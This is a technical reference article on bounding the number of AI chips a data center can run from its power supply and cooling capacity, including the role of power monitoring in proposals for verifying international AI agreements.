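# Electricity and cooling accounting as an upper bound on data-center compute

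## What power and cooling can show about a data center's chips

Electricity and cooling accounting is a way to work out the largest number of AI chips a data center can run at one time. An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers that train AI systems and run them for users. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips specialized for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Every running chip draws electricity and gives off heat, so a site's power supply and cooling plant limit how many can run at once.

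That limit is an upper bound, a number that the true value cannot exceed under stated assumptions. Unlike a best estimate, which may be too high or too low, it may be far above the number of chips actually present. The gap between the two is the slack, and most of the difficulty in the subject concerns it. The arithmetic is simple (roughly, the power available divided by the power each chip needs), but it is hard to know how much of a site's power reaches the chips and how little power a working chip can run on.

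### From the transmission line to the chip

A large site usually takes its power from high-voltage transmission lines. The utility has agreed to supply the site only up to a certain load, called the interconnection capacity. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage to a level the site can distribute, and the utility's meter is normally near this point. More transformers near the computer halls lower the voltage to a few hundred volts.

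Batteries cover the first moments of an outage, then backup generators, typically diesel, take over. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 diesel generators. US air-pollution rules largely confine backup generators to emergencies, since generators on the scale of a gigawatt (a billion watts) could reach the threshold for major permits within a few hours. They therefore add little to the power a site can lawfully count on from week to week, but any account of the site still has to include them.

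Some sites also have their own power plants, whose electricity doesn't pass through the utility meter. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, as starting on its own gas-fired generation and connecting to the grid to scale up. The utility's records for such a site cover only part of its electricity supply.

Inside the hall, distribution units divide the power among the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to around one volt. Every conversion loses a little energy as heat. AI racks are unusually dense. Nvidia's NVL72, for example, holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that does no AI work.

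### From the chip to the outdoor air

Almost all of that electricity ends up as heat. A chip's transistors switch by charging and discharging tiny stores of electric charge, and the resistance of the circuit turns the energy into heat almost at once. The result of a calculation holds no appreciable energy, and the signals that leave through network cables carry away a negligible share. The energy that fans give to the air also becomes heat as the air slows down. Once a hall reaches a steady temperature, heat has to leave it as fast as electricity comes in, so the hall's power draw can be measured either at the electricity meter or from the heat that the cooling plant removes.

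In a modern AI data center a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a separate loop of water, which leaves the computer hall. An engineer can measure the heat in that loop from the flow of water and its rise in temperature:

heat removed per second = mass of water per second × specific heat of water × temperature rise

Water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree Celsius it warms. Removing one megawatt of heat with a ten-degree rise in water temperature therefore requires a flow of about 24 liters per second.

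The heat then has to get outdoors, commonly through a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to a second loop of water, which runs to a cooling tower and sheds the heat by evaporation. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air across its coils instead and evaporates no water. Either way, the electricity used by the chiller's compressor also turns into heat, so the plant rejects more heat than the computers produced, and a careful analyst subtracts the difference. This equipment stands outside and is large enough for analysts to recognize in satellite images.

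A cooling plant's heat-rejection capacity is the rate at which it can move heat out of the building under stated weather conditions. The definition includes the weather because a chiller can remove less heat on a hot afternoon than on a cold night.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors compare a data center's metered power with its observed cooling equipment and the heat coming off the site. They would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Where cooling is evaporative, water use might serve as a rougher check. The paper quotes a range of 1,800 to 2,900 liters per megawatt-hour, which is too wide for counting chips but narrow enough to reveal a gross mismatch.

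### Power, energy and the boundary of the measurement

Power is the rate of energy use, so a chip that draws 700 watts for a full day uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours of energy. A site's load factor is its average load divided by its peak load over a period, so a site that peaks at 100 megawatts and averages 80 has a load factor of 0.8.

Rated power is the maximum draw a manufacturer states for a chip (its thermal design power) or for a whole server. Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, is rated at 700 watts. Measured power is what a meter records while the equipment runs a particular job, and it can be much lower.

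The power figure also depends on which equipment is counted. Going by the chip rating alone, 100,000 H100s need 70 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 130 megawatts for the same number of chips, because its figure comes from the data sheet of an eight-chip Nvidia server and so includes the ordinary processors, memory, fans and other parts in the box. IT power is broader still, covering all the servers, storage and network equipment, but not cooling or conversion losses. Facility power is everything the data center uses, including cooling, losses and lighting.

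Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of facility energy to IT energy over a period. If the 130 megawatts of servers sit in a building with a PUE of 1.2, the facility draws 156 megawatts, ignoring storage and networking. An analyst who divided 156 megawatts by 700 watts per chip would get about 223,000 chips. That is a correct upper bound, but it is close to useless because it is more than twice the true number.

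PUE is usually an annual average, which smooths out the hottest days, when cooling takes its largest share of the power. Calculations about capacity require the peak PUE, the ratio of the facility's power capacity to its IT power capacity.

Chips differ in speed as well as power draw, so analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of a single H100, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The power needed to supply one H100-equivalent falls as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, or about fourfold in three years. Converting a limit in megawatts to one in H100-equivalents therefore requires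 specifying which chips are, or could be, in the building.

### Installed, running, and how much work done

Discussions of power monitoring often conflate three questions: how many chips a site has installed, how many it can run at once, and how many operations those chips performed over some period. The answers can differ widely. For example, an operator might own 10,000 H100s, have wiring and cooling for 6,000, and have run 4,000 of them throughout June at an average of one third of their peak speed.

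Power use puts no upper limit on the 10,000, because a chip that is off draws nothing and the idle chips in this example don't show up on any meter. Few owners are likely to leave such expensive equipment in a storeroom, but this is a guess about their motives and doesn't set a limit. Someone has to go in and count the installed chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that an operator can show that chips are idle by cutting their power. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require this wherever other methods gave too little assurance, and inspectors or another approved mechanism would continually confirm that the chips stayed off.

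Power and cooling can bound the 6,000 for a given minimum power draw per working chip. The minimum matters because an operator who runs every chip slowly can fit more of them under the same limit. A meter reading from June would give a lower upper bound than the site's capacity does, but only for June.

The number of operations is harder to estimate than the number of chips. Multiplying 6,000 chips by their peak speed and by the 30 days of June gives a ceiling of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. The chips in the example performed about 3.4 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of that. Baker and colleagues warn that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements, such as its energy use. The share of its peak speed that a chip achieves ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Every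 operation uses energy, but the amount varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a worst case from measurements on Nvidia's A100, in which this variation would prevent a power record alone from ruling out hidden work that exceeds the machine's entire capacity for declared work.

### Power monitoring in proposals for AI agreements

Interest in the bound comes largely from people who design ways to check compliance with agreements on AI. They call the outside party that checks an operator's declaration the verifier. Suppose the operator in the example declares 5,500 chips. The verifier can count those chips and compare serial numbers, but this doesn't show whether the site holds others. If the site can power and cool only 6,000 chips, at most 500 undeclared chips can run alongside the declared ones. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues,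 a verifier must rule out undeclared clusters, whether inside known data centers or elsewhere, as well as undeclared uses of declared chips. A site's power limit bears most directly on undeclared clusters inside known data centers. It doesn't limit chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about.

In an early proposal, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed energy monitoring as one of ten verification methods. They grouped it with satellites and whistleblowers among the methods a state can use without the other side's consent. The state would obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. It would then convert a facility's energy use into an approximate number of operations to judge whether the facility was larger than the rules allowed. As a precedent, they cited economists who had compared China's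 reported growth with its energy consumption. They conceded that such coarse measurements might catch only large violations. Part of the coarseness comes from converting energy use into operations, which adds uncertainty about utilization. This step is unnecessary because whether a facility is too large depends on how many chips it can run.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call power accounting. An inspector estimates how much power the declared chips should draw, given their type and number, compares this with the actual draw, and treats an excess as a possible sign of undeclared chips. They say this becomes difficult where a data center mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips with ordinary computers, as many do. They consider power a poor way to find secret sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and they cite an estimate that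 some 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, any of which could house such a cluster. They recommend tracking the chips themselves from the factory onward.

Baker and colleagues also prefer to account for chips rather than electricity, which has too many other uses. They grant that AI data centers are unusually easy to recognize by their electrical load and often have a dedicated substation, though spreading the chips out would make them harder to recognize. Their scheme still uses power meters as one of several sensors at declared sites. A few standard meters may be enough to measure the power draw of a whole data center, but that total includes cooling and all other equipment, and each item the verifier has to subtract adds error. Metering every chip separately would remove much of this error, but it might require redesigning the servers and installing thousands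 of small devices between the chips and their power supplies.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits power and thermal measurements for verification, along with inspectors, cameras and mechanisms built into the chips. It would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s have a combined rating of 11.2 kilowatts, about the draw of one ordinary rack, so power readings at a substation could not be used to enforce that threshold. For international verification, a table in the draft rates power monitoring as very useful for locating clusters of 100,000 or 10,000 H100-equivalents but gives it no rating at 1,000 or below. By the same table's figures, 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's proposed limit, in under twelve days.

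Those grades concern the search for undeclared sites. At a known site, the verifier can meter the supply directly. Precision then depends on the meters and on how well the verifier understands the overheads, and it may still be modest. At a site with 100 megawatts of IT power, a 5 percent uncertainty is 5 megawatts, enough for about 3,800 H100s at the server rating that Scher and Thiergart use.

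## How a capacity limit becomes a maximum number of chips

The largest number of chips that can run at once is the site's capacity divided by the lowest power at which a chip can work:

N ≤ min(S / a, H / b) / p

- N is the number of chips running at the same moment.
- S is the most electrical power the site can deliver at that moment from all its sources, including the grid, its own generators and its batteries.
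- a is facility power divided by IT power at that moment, which can't be lower than 1.
- H is the heat-rejection capacity, after subtracting the heat that the cooling plant itself produces.
- b is the heat that the plant has to remove divided by IT power. It is slightly above 1, because lights and power supplies also warm the building.
- p is the lowest IT power at which one chip can usefully run, including its share of the server, network and storage around it.

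The "min" means the smaller of the two quotients applies. For example, ignoring overhead, a site with 100 megawatts of electricity and cooling for 90 megawatts can power 100,000 one-kilowatt chips but cool only 90,000, so the limit is 90,000.

For the result to be an upper bound, any error in the inputs must allow more chips, not fewer. S and H must be at least as high as their true values, and a, b and p must be no higher than theirs. A verifier who knows nothing about the building's overhead should set a and b to 1, as if the building had none. No real data center achieves this, but the assumption can only raise the limit. For the same reason, H should be the plant's capacity on a cold night.

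The word "usefully" excludes chips that are switched on but idle. Kimpson and colleagues recorded an idle A100 drawing between 63 and 96 watts. Using such a figure for p would make the maximum number of chips too high to be useful.

### Estimates and bounds

Most published chip counts are estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the organization's data-center database, gives this formula:

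number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's rating, which is 700 watts for an H100. Server overhead accounts for the other parts in the server, and IT overhead accounts for the IT equipment outside it. For an H100, these are factors of about 1.82 and 1.14, respectively. To convert facility power to IT power, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

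A formula for estimating the number of chips looks much like the bounding formula, but its inputs are typical values. Some will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Epoch AI reckons that 80 percent of its IT-power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In an upper bound, the errors all push the chip count up, and they compound because the formula multiplies and divides the inputs.

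Dividing a site's power capacity by the rated power of a chip or server understates the number of chips the site can run if the equipment draws less than its rating. A verifier who needs an upper bound can't accept that error. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that many estimates of the energy used in AI training multiply the same rating by the training time. If the equipment draws less than its rating, those estimates are too high, which may be acceptable to someone who wants a cautious figure.

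### A site limited to 100 megawatts

If a site can draw 100 megawatts and has ample cooling, Epoch AI's typical values give about 57,000 H100s. The table relaxes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical values: peak PUE 1.2, rated server power, 14% for other IT equipment | 1.74 kW | 57,000 | |
| No IT equipment outside the servers | 1.53 kW | 65,000 | × 1.14 |
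| No cooling or conversion losses | 1.27 kW | 78,000 | × 1.20 |
| Measured peak of the server in place of its rating | 1.06 kW | 94,000 | × 1.20 |
| A newer, liquid-cooled server | 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent | 151,500 H100-equivalents | × 1.61 |

The four factors multiply to about 2.6, which puts the limit at more than twice the estimate, even though no single assumption is unreasonable except that of a building with no overhead. The estimate itself also depends on which typical values are chosen. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which covers a separate dataset of GPU clusters, describes a formula with no separate allowance for outside IT equipment and an average PUE of 1.14 for AI data centers in 2023. With those values, the same site would hold about 69,000 H100s.

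The 1.27 kilowatts is an eight-chip server's rated power of 10.2 kilowatts divided by eight. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) found that such a server peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts during training. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the peak as 8.48 kilowatts, or 1.06 per chip. It also gives the 0.66 figure for a server built around Nvidia's GB200, but that figure is based on rated power. If the newer server also peaked 17 percent below its rating, the limit would rise to about 182,000 H100-equivalents.

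The choice of chip has the largest effect on the maximum, which goes out of date as new chips arrive. Nvidia lists 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs, now in full production, for a 100-megawatt site. Their combined peak speed is 160 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) and 700 exaflops in 8-bit. That is 162,000 H100-equivalents under the 16-bit definition in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but 354,000 under the 8-bit definition that Epoch AI uses. A limit in H100-equivalents is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the number format.

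The figure of 40,000 GPUs is not an upper bound either, because Nvidia's figure describes a working site with cooling and networks. Nvidia also reports that in tests of inference (running finished models for users), it cut the power provisioned for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs from 136 kilowatts to 101 without losing throughput. At 101 kilowatts per rack, 100 megawatts would supply 990 racks, or about 71,000 GPUs, if no power were set aside for overhead.

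The company's power budget for a 100-megawatt site assigns 20 megawatts to facility overhead, 10 to losses in the racks and 60 to AI work. The remaining 10 go unused during failures, restarts and pauses to save progress. A limit on how many chips can run at once has to include those 10 megawatts, because the power is available whenever everything is working, though an estimate of average output can reasonably deduct them.

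### A check against a real site

Few operators publish both a site's power supply and its chip count. Meta has done so in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a data center with a nominal 150 megawatts and about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Meta's planners also divided a power budget by the power per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rack and network. They limited each GPU to 960 watts rather than its maximum of 1,200, because the extra GPUs that would fit more than made up for the loss of speed in each one. They also subtracted roughly 10 percent from each rack's total power, because its parts rarely all reach peak power at the same time.

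An outsider working from maximum ratings would have calculated too low an upper bound for this site. The parts of one 36-GPU rack have a combined maximum draw of 72 kilowatts. At that draw, the nominal 150 megawatts would power 75,000 GPUs, about 8,000 fewer than the site has, even with no allowance for cooling.

The nominal capacity is also misleading. The site has 60 main switchboards, each rated at around 3 megawatts, so they could carry 180 megawatts if the utility supplied it. At the 49.2 kilowatts that Meta actually provisioned per rack, that would power about 132,000 GPUs, 1.6 times the real number. This limit is valid but loose, and it would be higher still if it allowed for GPUs running below 960 watts.

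### How little power a chip can run on

The same problem affects the limit of 94,000 H100s in the 100-megawatt example. That limit assumes the chips run at full speed, because it uses the 1.06 kilowatts per chip that the server drew at its busiest. An operator can lower that draw by capping each chip's power in software.

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) measured how much a chip slows down when it runs at lower power. In a test that continued the training of a language model, an H100 processed about 30,300 words and word fragments per second at 700 watts. It kept 82 percent of that speed at 400 watts, but only 32 percent at 200 watts.

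These results can be carried over to the 100-megawatt site. If the eight chips in the measured server drew their full 700 watts at its peak, the other parts took about 360 watts per chip. Assuming that this stays constant:

| Cap per H100 | IT power per chip | H100s in 100 MW | Combined speed, as full-speed H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 1.06 kW | 94,000 | 94,000 |
| 400 W | 0.76 kW | 132,000 | 108,000 |
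| 200 W | 0.56 kW | 179,000 | 57,000 |

As the power cap on each chip falls, the number of chips keeps rising, but the total work they can do rises only at first. A verifier who needs to limit the chip count therefore has to assume the lowest workable power. A verifier concerned with how much computing the site can do should assume the most efficient setting, which on these figures gives only 15 percent more computing than full speed. The most efficient setting varies with the job. In the benchmark, it was 300 watts for three of the five jobs run on the H100 and 400 watts for the other two. However, the calculation allowed only 100 watts of overhead for a whole server, and higher overhead favors running each chip faster.

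A software power cap is also weak evidence of how much power a chip draws. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Nvidia H200 capped at 200 watts drew about 250 watts on a memory-intensive job. So p should come from power measured at the server while the chip is doing real work.

### Peak and average

The formula limits the number of chips running at a single moment, whereas many records of electricity use cover longer periods. A site that used 36,000 megawatt-hours in June averaged 50 megawatts. It may have drawn 50 megawatts all month, or 100 for half the month and nothing for the rest. If each H100 needs 1.06 kilowatts, no more than 47,000 were running on average, though 94,000 could have run for half the month.

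Many business customers' bills also include a demand figure, which is closer to the peak. Roseville Electric's *Demand charges* bases it on the highest 15-minute average in the month, and Eversource's *Electricity Demand Charges Explained* gives an interval of 15 to 30 minutes. AI training commonly takes days or weeks, so a chip that ran for only a few minutes between readings would contribute very little to a training run.

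Equipment ratings are closer to an instantaneous limit, but circuit breakers allow short overloads. Ardestani and colleagues report that a panel feeding the racks at Meta's site may tolerate 10 percent above its rating for 17 minutes, but trips within a minute at 40 percent above. A rating is therefore a sound limit for anything that runs for hours.

Batteries complicate both kinds of record. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) expresses a site's draw from the grid as the sum of IT, cooling and battery power, where battery power is positive during charging and negative during discharge. If the 100-megawatt site has batteries that can supply 20 megawatts for four hours, it can run 120 megawatts of equipment for that time, enough for 113,000 H100s at 1.06 kilowatts each, while the utility meter never reads above 100. The batteries then have to recharge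 from the same connection, with some loss. Over a month they add nothing to the energy available, so the limit for chips running continuously is still 94,000. S should therefore include the batteries when estimating the limit at one moment, and exclude them when estimating it over a period much longer than they last.

Weather also changes the limit because it affects how much power cooling uses. Ren and colleagues reproduce simulations of an efficient liquid-cooled data center in Virginia and in Texas. Its annual PUE is below 1.05, but in the hottest hours its PUE often exceeds 1.15, and high cooling demand lasts 5 to 12 hours a day for several months. At 100 megawatts of facility power, a PUE of 1.15 leaves 87 megawatts for IT equipment, while a PUE of 1.05 leaves 95. The extra power available in cool weather would run about 7,800 more H100s. Ren and colleagues say operators usually size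 their sites for the summer peak, so this winter margin often goes unused, but an upper bound still has to include it.

Cooling with water can also leave more of a site's power for computing. Ren and colleagues cite one company's figures for Central Europe, where evaporative cooling lowered the peak PUE from 1.35 to 1.10. That would raise the IT power of a 100-megawatt site from 74 to 91 megawatts with no change to the grid connection. A verifier who has established a high overhead therefore needs to check that the cooling system has not changed since.

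### What the verifier can subtract

Knowing more about the site lowers the limit. If inspectors have established that every chip in the 100-megawatt building is an H100 running at full speed, the 0.66-kilowatt figure no longer applies and the limit falls from 151,500 H100-equivalents to 94,000. If they have also shown that facility power is never less than 1.1 times IT power, the limit falls to 86,000. The inspection has to cover the whole building, because any undeclared chips might be newer than the declared ones and need less power.

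The power accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe can also be written as a bound, this time on undeclared chips:

U ≤ (M / a − D × d) / p

Here U is the number of undeclared chips running, M is the metered facility power, D is the number of declared chips, and d is the least IT power each declared chip could have drawn while doing its declared work. The other symbols are as before, except that p now refers to the undeclared chips. A safe bound requires a low value for d, because any power not attributed to declared chips is available for undeclared ones.

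Suppose an operator declares 60,000 H100s and the IT equipment draws 63.6 megawatts. At 1.06 kilowatts per chip, the declared chips account for all of that power. But Parshall cites measurements in which even the heaviest jobs averaged no more than 76 percent of the server's rating, or 0.97 kilowatts per chip. If the declared chips drew only that much, they used 58.1 megawatts, and the other 5.5 megawatts could have powered 5,100 more H100s or 8,300 H100-equivalents of newer hardware. This error can occur even with a perfect meter, because it comes from not knowing how heavily the declared chips were used.

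With the same uncertainty, a site with 6,000 declared chips would have room for only about 500 hidden H100s. Kimpson and colleagues write that "more legitimate work offers more cover". A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents might draw 0.66 megawatts, or only 11 watts for each of the 60,000 declared chips. To rule it out by subtraction, the verifier would have to know the average draw of the declared chips to within about 1 percent.

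Subtraction also requires the declared chips to have been running. Kimpson and colleagues assume that some other method has confirmed the declared work, because a power meter can't confirm it. Otherwise the chips might have been idle, and the verifier could safely subtract only their idle draw, or nothing if they might have been off.

The verifier can avoid much of this guesswork by putting a separate meter on the circuits that feed the declared racks. The verifier then subtracts one meter reading from the other, and d drops out of the calculation. On a 63.6-megawatt load, an error of 0.5 percent, a common accuracy class for billing meters, is about 0.3 megawatts, enough to power about 300 H100s. The other meter adds its own error, and the verifier still has to account for the cooling and network equipment on the remaining circuits.

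## Measured power per chip and how it differs from the rating

The 1.06 kilowatts per H100 in the 100-megawatt example comes from measurements of one air-cooled server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Latif and colleagues ran three training jobs on it and recorded its power draw once a minute from the rack's power distribution unit. Their figures therefore cover the whole server, including the fans and the losses in the power supplies.

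| Load on the eight-chip server | GPU utilization | Median draw | Share of the 10.2 kW rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| Image classifier, batches of 512 images | 36% | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| Image classifier, batches of 4,096 images | 77% | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Language model with 13 billion parameters | 93% | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test of GPUs, processors and memory | 100% | 8.43 kW | 83% |

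The highest reading in training was 8.42 kilowatts. Parshall gives the training peak as 8.48 kilowatts, which was the peak of the stress test. Correcting this changes the number of chips by less than 1 percent.

Measurements of one server can't establish the maximum for every server with the same rating. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* combines the Brookhaven readings with records from a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, covering nine training jobs in total on 1 to 64 servers. In one job a server reached 8.76 kilowatts, more than the Brookhaven machine drew in its stress test. The company's servers had different processors and more memory, and the company logged their power about every two seconds. The most demanding job averaged 7.79 kilowatts per server, or 76 percent of the rating, and the least demanding averaged 4.6 kilowatts.

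The low draws matter more for an upper bound. The small-batch classifier drew 4.68 kilowatts per server, or 585 watts per chip, and at that draw 100 megawatts would run 171,000 chips instead of 94,000. Training took 27 hours and 123 kilowatt-hours with small batches, but about 5 hours and 30 kilowatt-hours with large batches for the same number of passes through the data. The small-batch chips probably spent much of their time waiting for data. On a fixed supply, an operator using small batches would run more chips but finish about a quarter as many training runs.

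The spread matters most to a verifier who subtracts the power of declared chips from a meter reading. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* gives a formula that predicts a server's average power from the type of model and the number of operations per training step. Its energy estimates were off by about 11 percent on average for the jobs used to fit it and 5.4 percent for four others, while estimates from ratings were off by 27 to 37 percent. If 60,000 declared H100s drew 58 megawatts and the errors all ran in the same direction, even a 5.4 percent error would be about 3 megawatts, enough to power some 3,000 undeclared chips.

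### From one server to a whole site

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured power on servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, each with four H100s and two processors. They read the sensors built into the H100s and processors ten times a second. Nvidia gives its sensors' error as plus or minus 5 percent. The method leaves out fans, networking and power-supply losses.

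In a stress test, the H100s averaged 696 watts, almost exactly their 700-watt rating. This suggests that most of the gap between measured and rated power at Brookhaven was in the other parts of the server. The server's 10.2-kilowatt rating leaves 4.6 kilowatts for those parts, while the earlier estimate of 360 watts per chip puts them at only about 2.9 kilowatts.

Real jobs drew less power than the stress test, and their power use was uneven. The power draw of 16 servers training an image generator fluctuated between roughly 12 and 48 kilowatts. A server answering questions with a 70-billion-parameter language model levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts, or 80 percent of its 3.52-kilowatt rating, even when requests arrived faster.

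The researchers then used these recordings to simulate two data centers over a full year. One had 10 megawatts of IT capacity and ran training jobs in a pattern taken from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The other had 1 megawatt and served users in a pattern taken from Microsoft's cloud. Even with every server busy, the first never drew more than about 73 percent of its capacity and the second never more than 80 percent. At that peak, the 10-megawatt site could run about 3,900 servers, compared with the 2,840 calculated by dividing its capacity by each server's rated power. These are modeled figures, and a site full of more demanding jobs would have less spare capacity. Vercellino and colleagues suggest that designers might install smaller electrical equipment, but a verifier has to assume that an operator might add servers instead.

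Sensors inside the equipment can also be inaccurate. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently reported more power than an oscilloscope measured at the rack's input. This error is safe for an operator trying not to overload a circuit, but it would lead a verifier to attribute to the declared chips power that other chips may have used.

### Idle chips and lightly loaded ones

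An idle H100 in Colorado drew 72.5 watts, about a tenth of its rating. The idle server at Brookhaven drew 232 watts per chip, so if its chips idled at the same level, about 160 watts per chip went to fans, processors, memory and other parts. In the simulated 10-megawatt site with a fifth of its servers busy, idle servers account for about 40 percent of the average draw.

A verifier who can't confirm what work the declared chips are doing can subtract only their idle draw, and so has to allow for far more undeclared chips. For the operator with 60,000 declared H100s and 63.6 megawatts of IT load, the declared chips would draw 14 megawatts if idle. The other 49.6 megawatts could run about 47,000 undeclared H100s, compared with 5,100 when the declared chips were known to be doing heavy work.

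A chip can draw a lot of power without doing useful work. When thousands of chips pause together during training, the sudden drop in load can disturb the grid. Ardestani and colleagues describe software that fills these pauses with throwaway calculations, which draw nearly 800 watts per GB200.

Chips that are doing useful work can also draw far less than their rating. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, measured Nvidia's B200 and B300, rated at 1,000 and 1,100 watts. Both drew 92 to 97 percent of their rating when running a large image model built from a few big matrix multiplications. On another image model, made up of many small steps, the B300 drew only 36 percent, or about 400 watts, because it sat idle between steps. It also ran this model 5.6 times slower than the older B200 did. Zand and colleagues suspect immature software or delays in launching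 each step, but they can't tell which from their data.

Text generation can draw even less power. A chip has to read the model from memory to produce each new word or word fragment, and the speed of the memory limits how fast it can do this. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that a GPU rated at 700 watts drew between 150 and 215 watts when generating text for one request at a time. With some models, it drew close to 700 watts when serving a large batch of long answers. Ujeniya and colleagues also saw power draw differ by up to 100 watts depending on whether the data were random or constant numbers.

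The lowest useful power per chip therefore depends on the work a verifier wants to rule out. If an H100 generates text at 150 watts and its share of the rest of the server draws another 160 watts, a 100-megawatt supply could run more than 320,000 H100s. An agreement that restricts only large training runs can assume a higher minimum power per chip, which gives a tighter upper bound on the number of chips.

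### Ratings of current hardware

Manufacturers rate chips, servers and racks separately. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists the B200 as "configurable up to 1000 W", so the rating is the highest power limit the owner can set. Nvidia rates a server with eight B200s at a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts. Its *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists 56 kilowatts for a rack of four eight-chip B300 servers, or about 14 kilowatts per server.

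Lenovo Press lists 135 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GB300s, with peaks of up to 155 kilowatts on some workloads, so a rating of this kind is not a strict maximum. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (November 2026) found no published power figure for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and assumed 220 kilowatts, based on figures from an analyst firm and a server maker.

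| Hardware | Chip alone | Server or rack | Server or rack power per chip | Power per H100-equivalent (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8 chips | 700 W | 10.2 kW | 1.28 kW | 1.28 kW |
| B200, 8 chips | 1,000 W | 14.3 kW | 1.79 kW | 0.79 kW |
| GB200, 4 chips | 1,200 W | just over 6 kW | 1.5 kW | 0.66 kW |
| GB300, 72 chips | | 135 kW | 1.88 kW | 0.74 kW |
| Rubin, 72 chips | | 220 kW (assumed) | 3.06 kW | 0.35 kW |

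The last column uses peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For Blackwell chips, this is half of Nvidia's headline speed, which assumes that half of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. The GB300 looks slightly worse than the GB200 partly because its rack includes network switches, and partly because its main improvement is in 4-bit arithmetic, where it is about 1.7 times as fast as the B200. Rubin's advantage also depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, its figure would be 0.76 kilowatts, no better than the GB200's.

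The Rubin figure of 220 kilowatts per rack is also a maximum, and using it would give a false upper bound. At that power, 100 megawatts would supply about 32,700 GPUs, even with nothing set aside for cooling or conversion losses, but Nvidia lists 40,000 for a working site of that size.

For chips from other companies, a verifier may not have a power rating. Epoch AI could not find one for Google's TPU v5p or for some Chinese chips. A verifier could instead estimate power per unit of computing from figures for a whole site, such as Epoch AI's figures for Google's data center in Omaha.

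### Running chips below their rating

When an owner caps a chip's power, the chip lowers its clock speed and voltage. The power used in switching is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a larger percentage than the clock speed does. At very low caps this stops working, because the memory still runs at its normal clock speed and leaves little power for computation. Ujeniya and colleagues found that the memory of an H200 could draw about 220 watts. With a 200-watt cap and a memory-heavy job, the chip's cores slowed to 345 megahertz, from a normal maximum of 1,980.

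*AI Application Benchmarking* measured speed at six power caps. The table applies the paper's H100 results for text generation and image-classifier training to a fixed power supply. The calculation assumes that each chip draws exactly its cap and that the rest of the server draws 360 watts per chip.

| Cap per H100 | Chips on the same supply | Speed per chip, text | Total speed, text | Speed per chip, images | Total speed, images |
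|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 600 W | 1.10 | 98% | 1.09 | 97% | 1.07 |
| 500 W | 1.23 | 93% | 1.14 | 92% | 1.13 |
| 400 W | 1.39 | 84% | 1.17 | 85% | 1.18 |
| 300 W | 1.61 | 67% | 1.08 | 70% | 1.13 |
| 200 W | 1.89 | 36% | 0.67 | 38% | 0.72 |

At the best setting, 400 watts, the same supply can run 39 percent more chips, which together do 17 or 18 percent more work. In the 100-megawatt example, this raises the limit on computing from the equivalent of 94,000 full-speed H100s to about 111,000.

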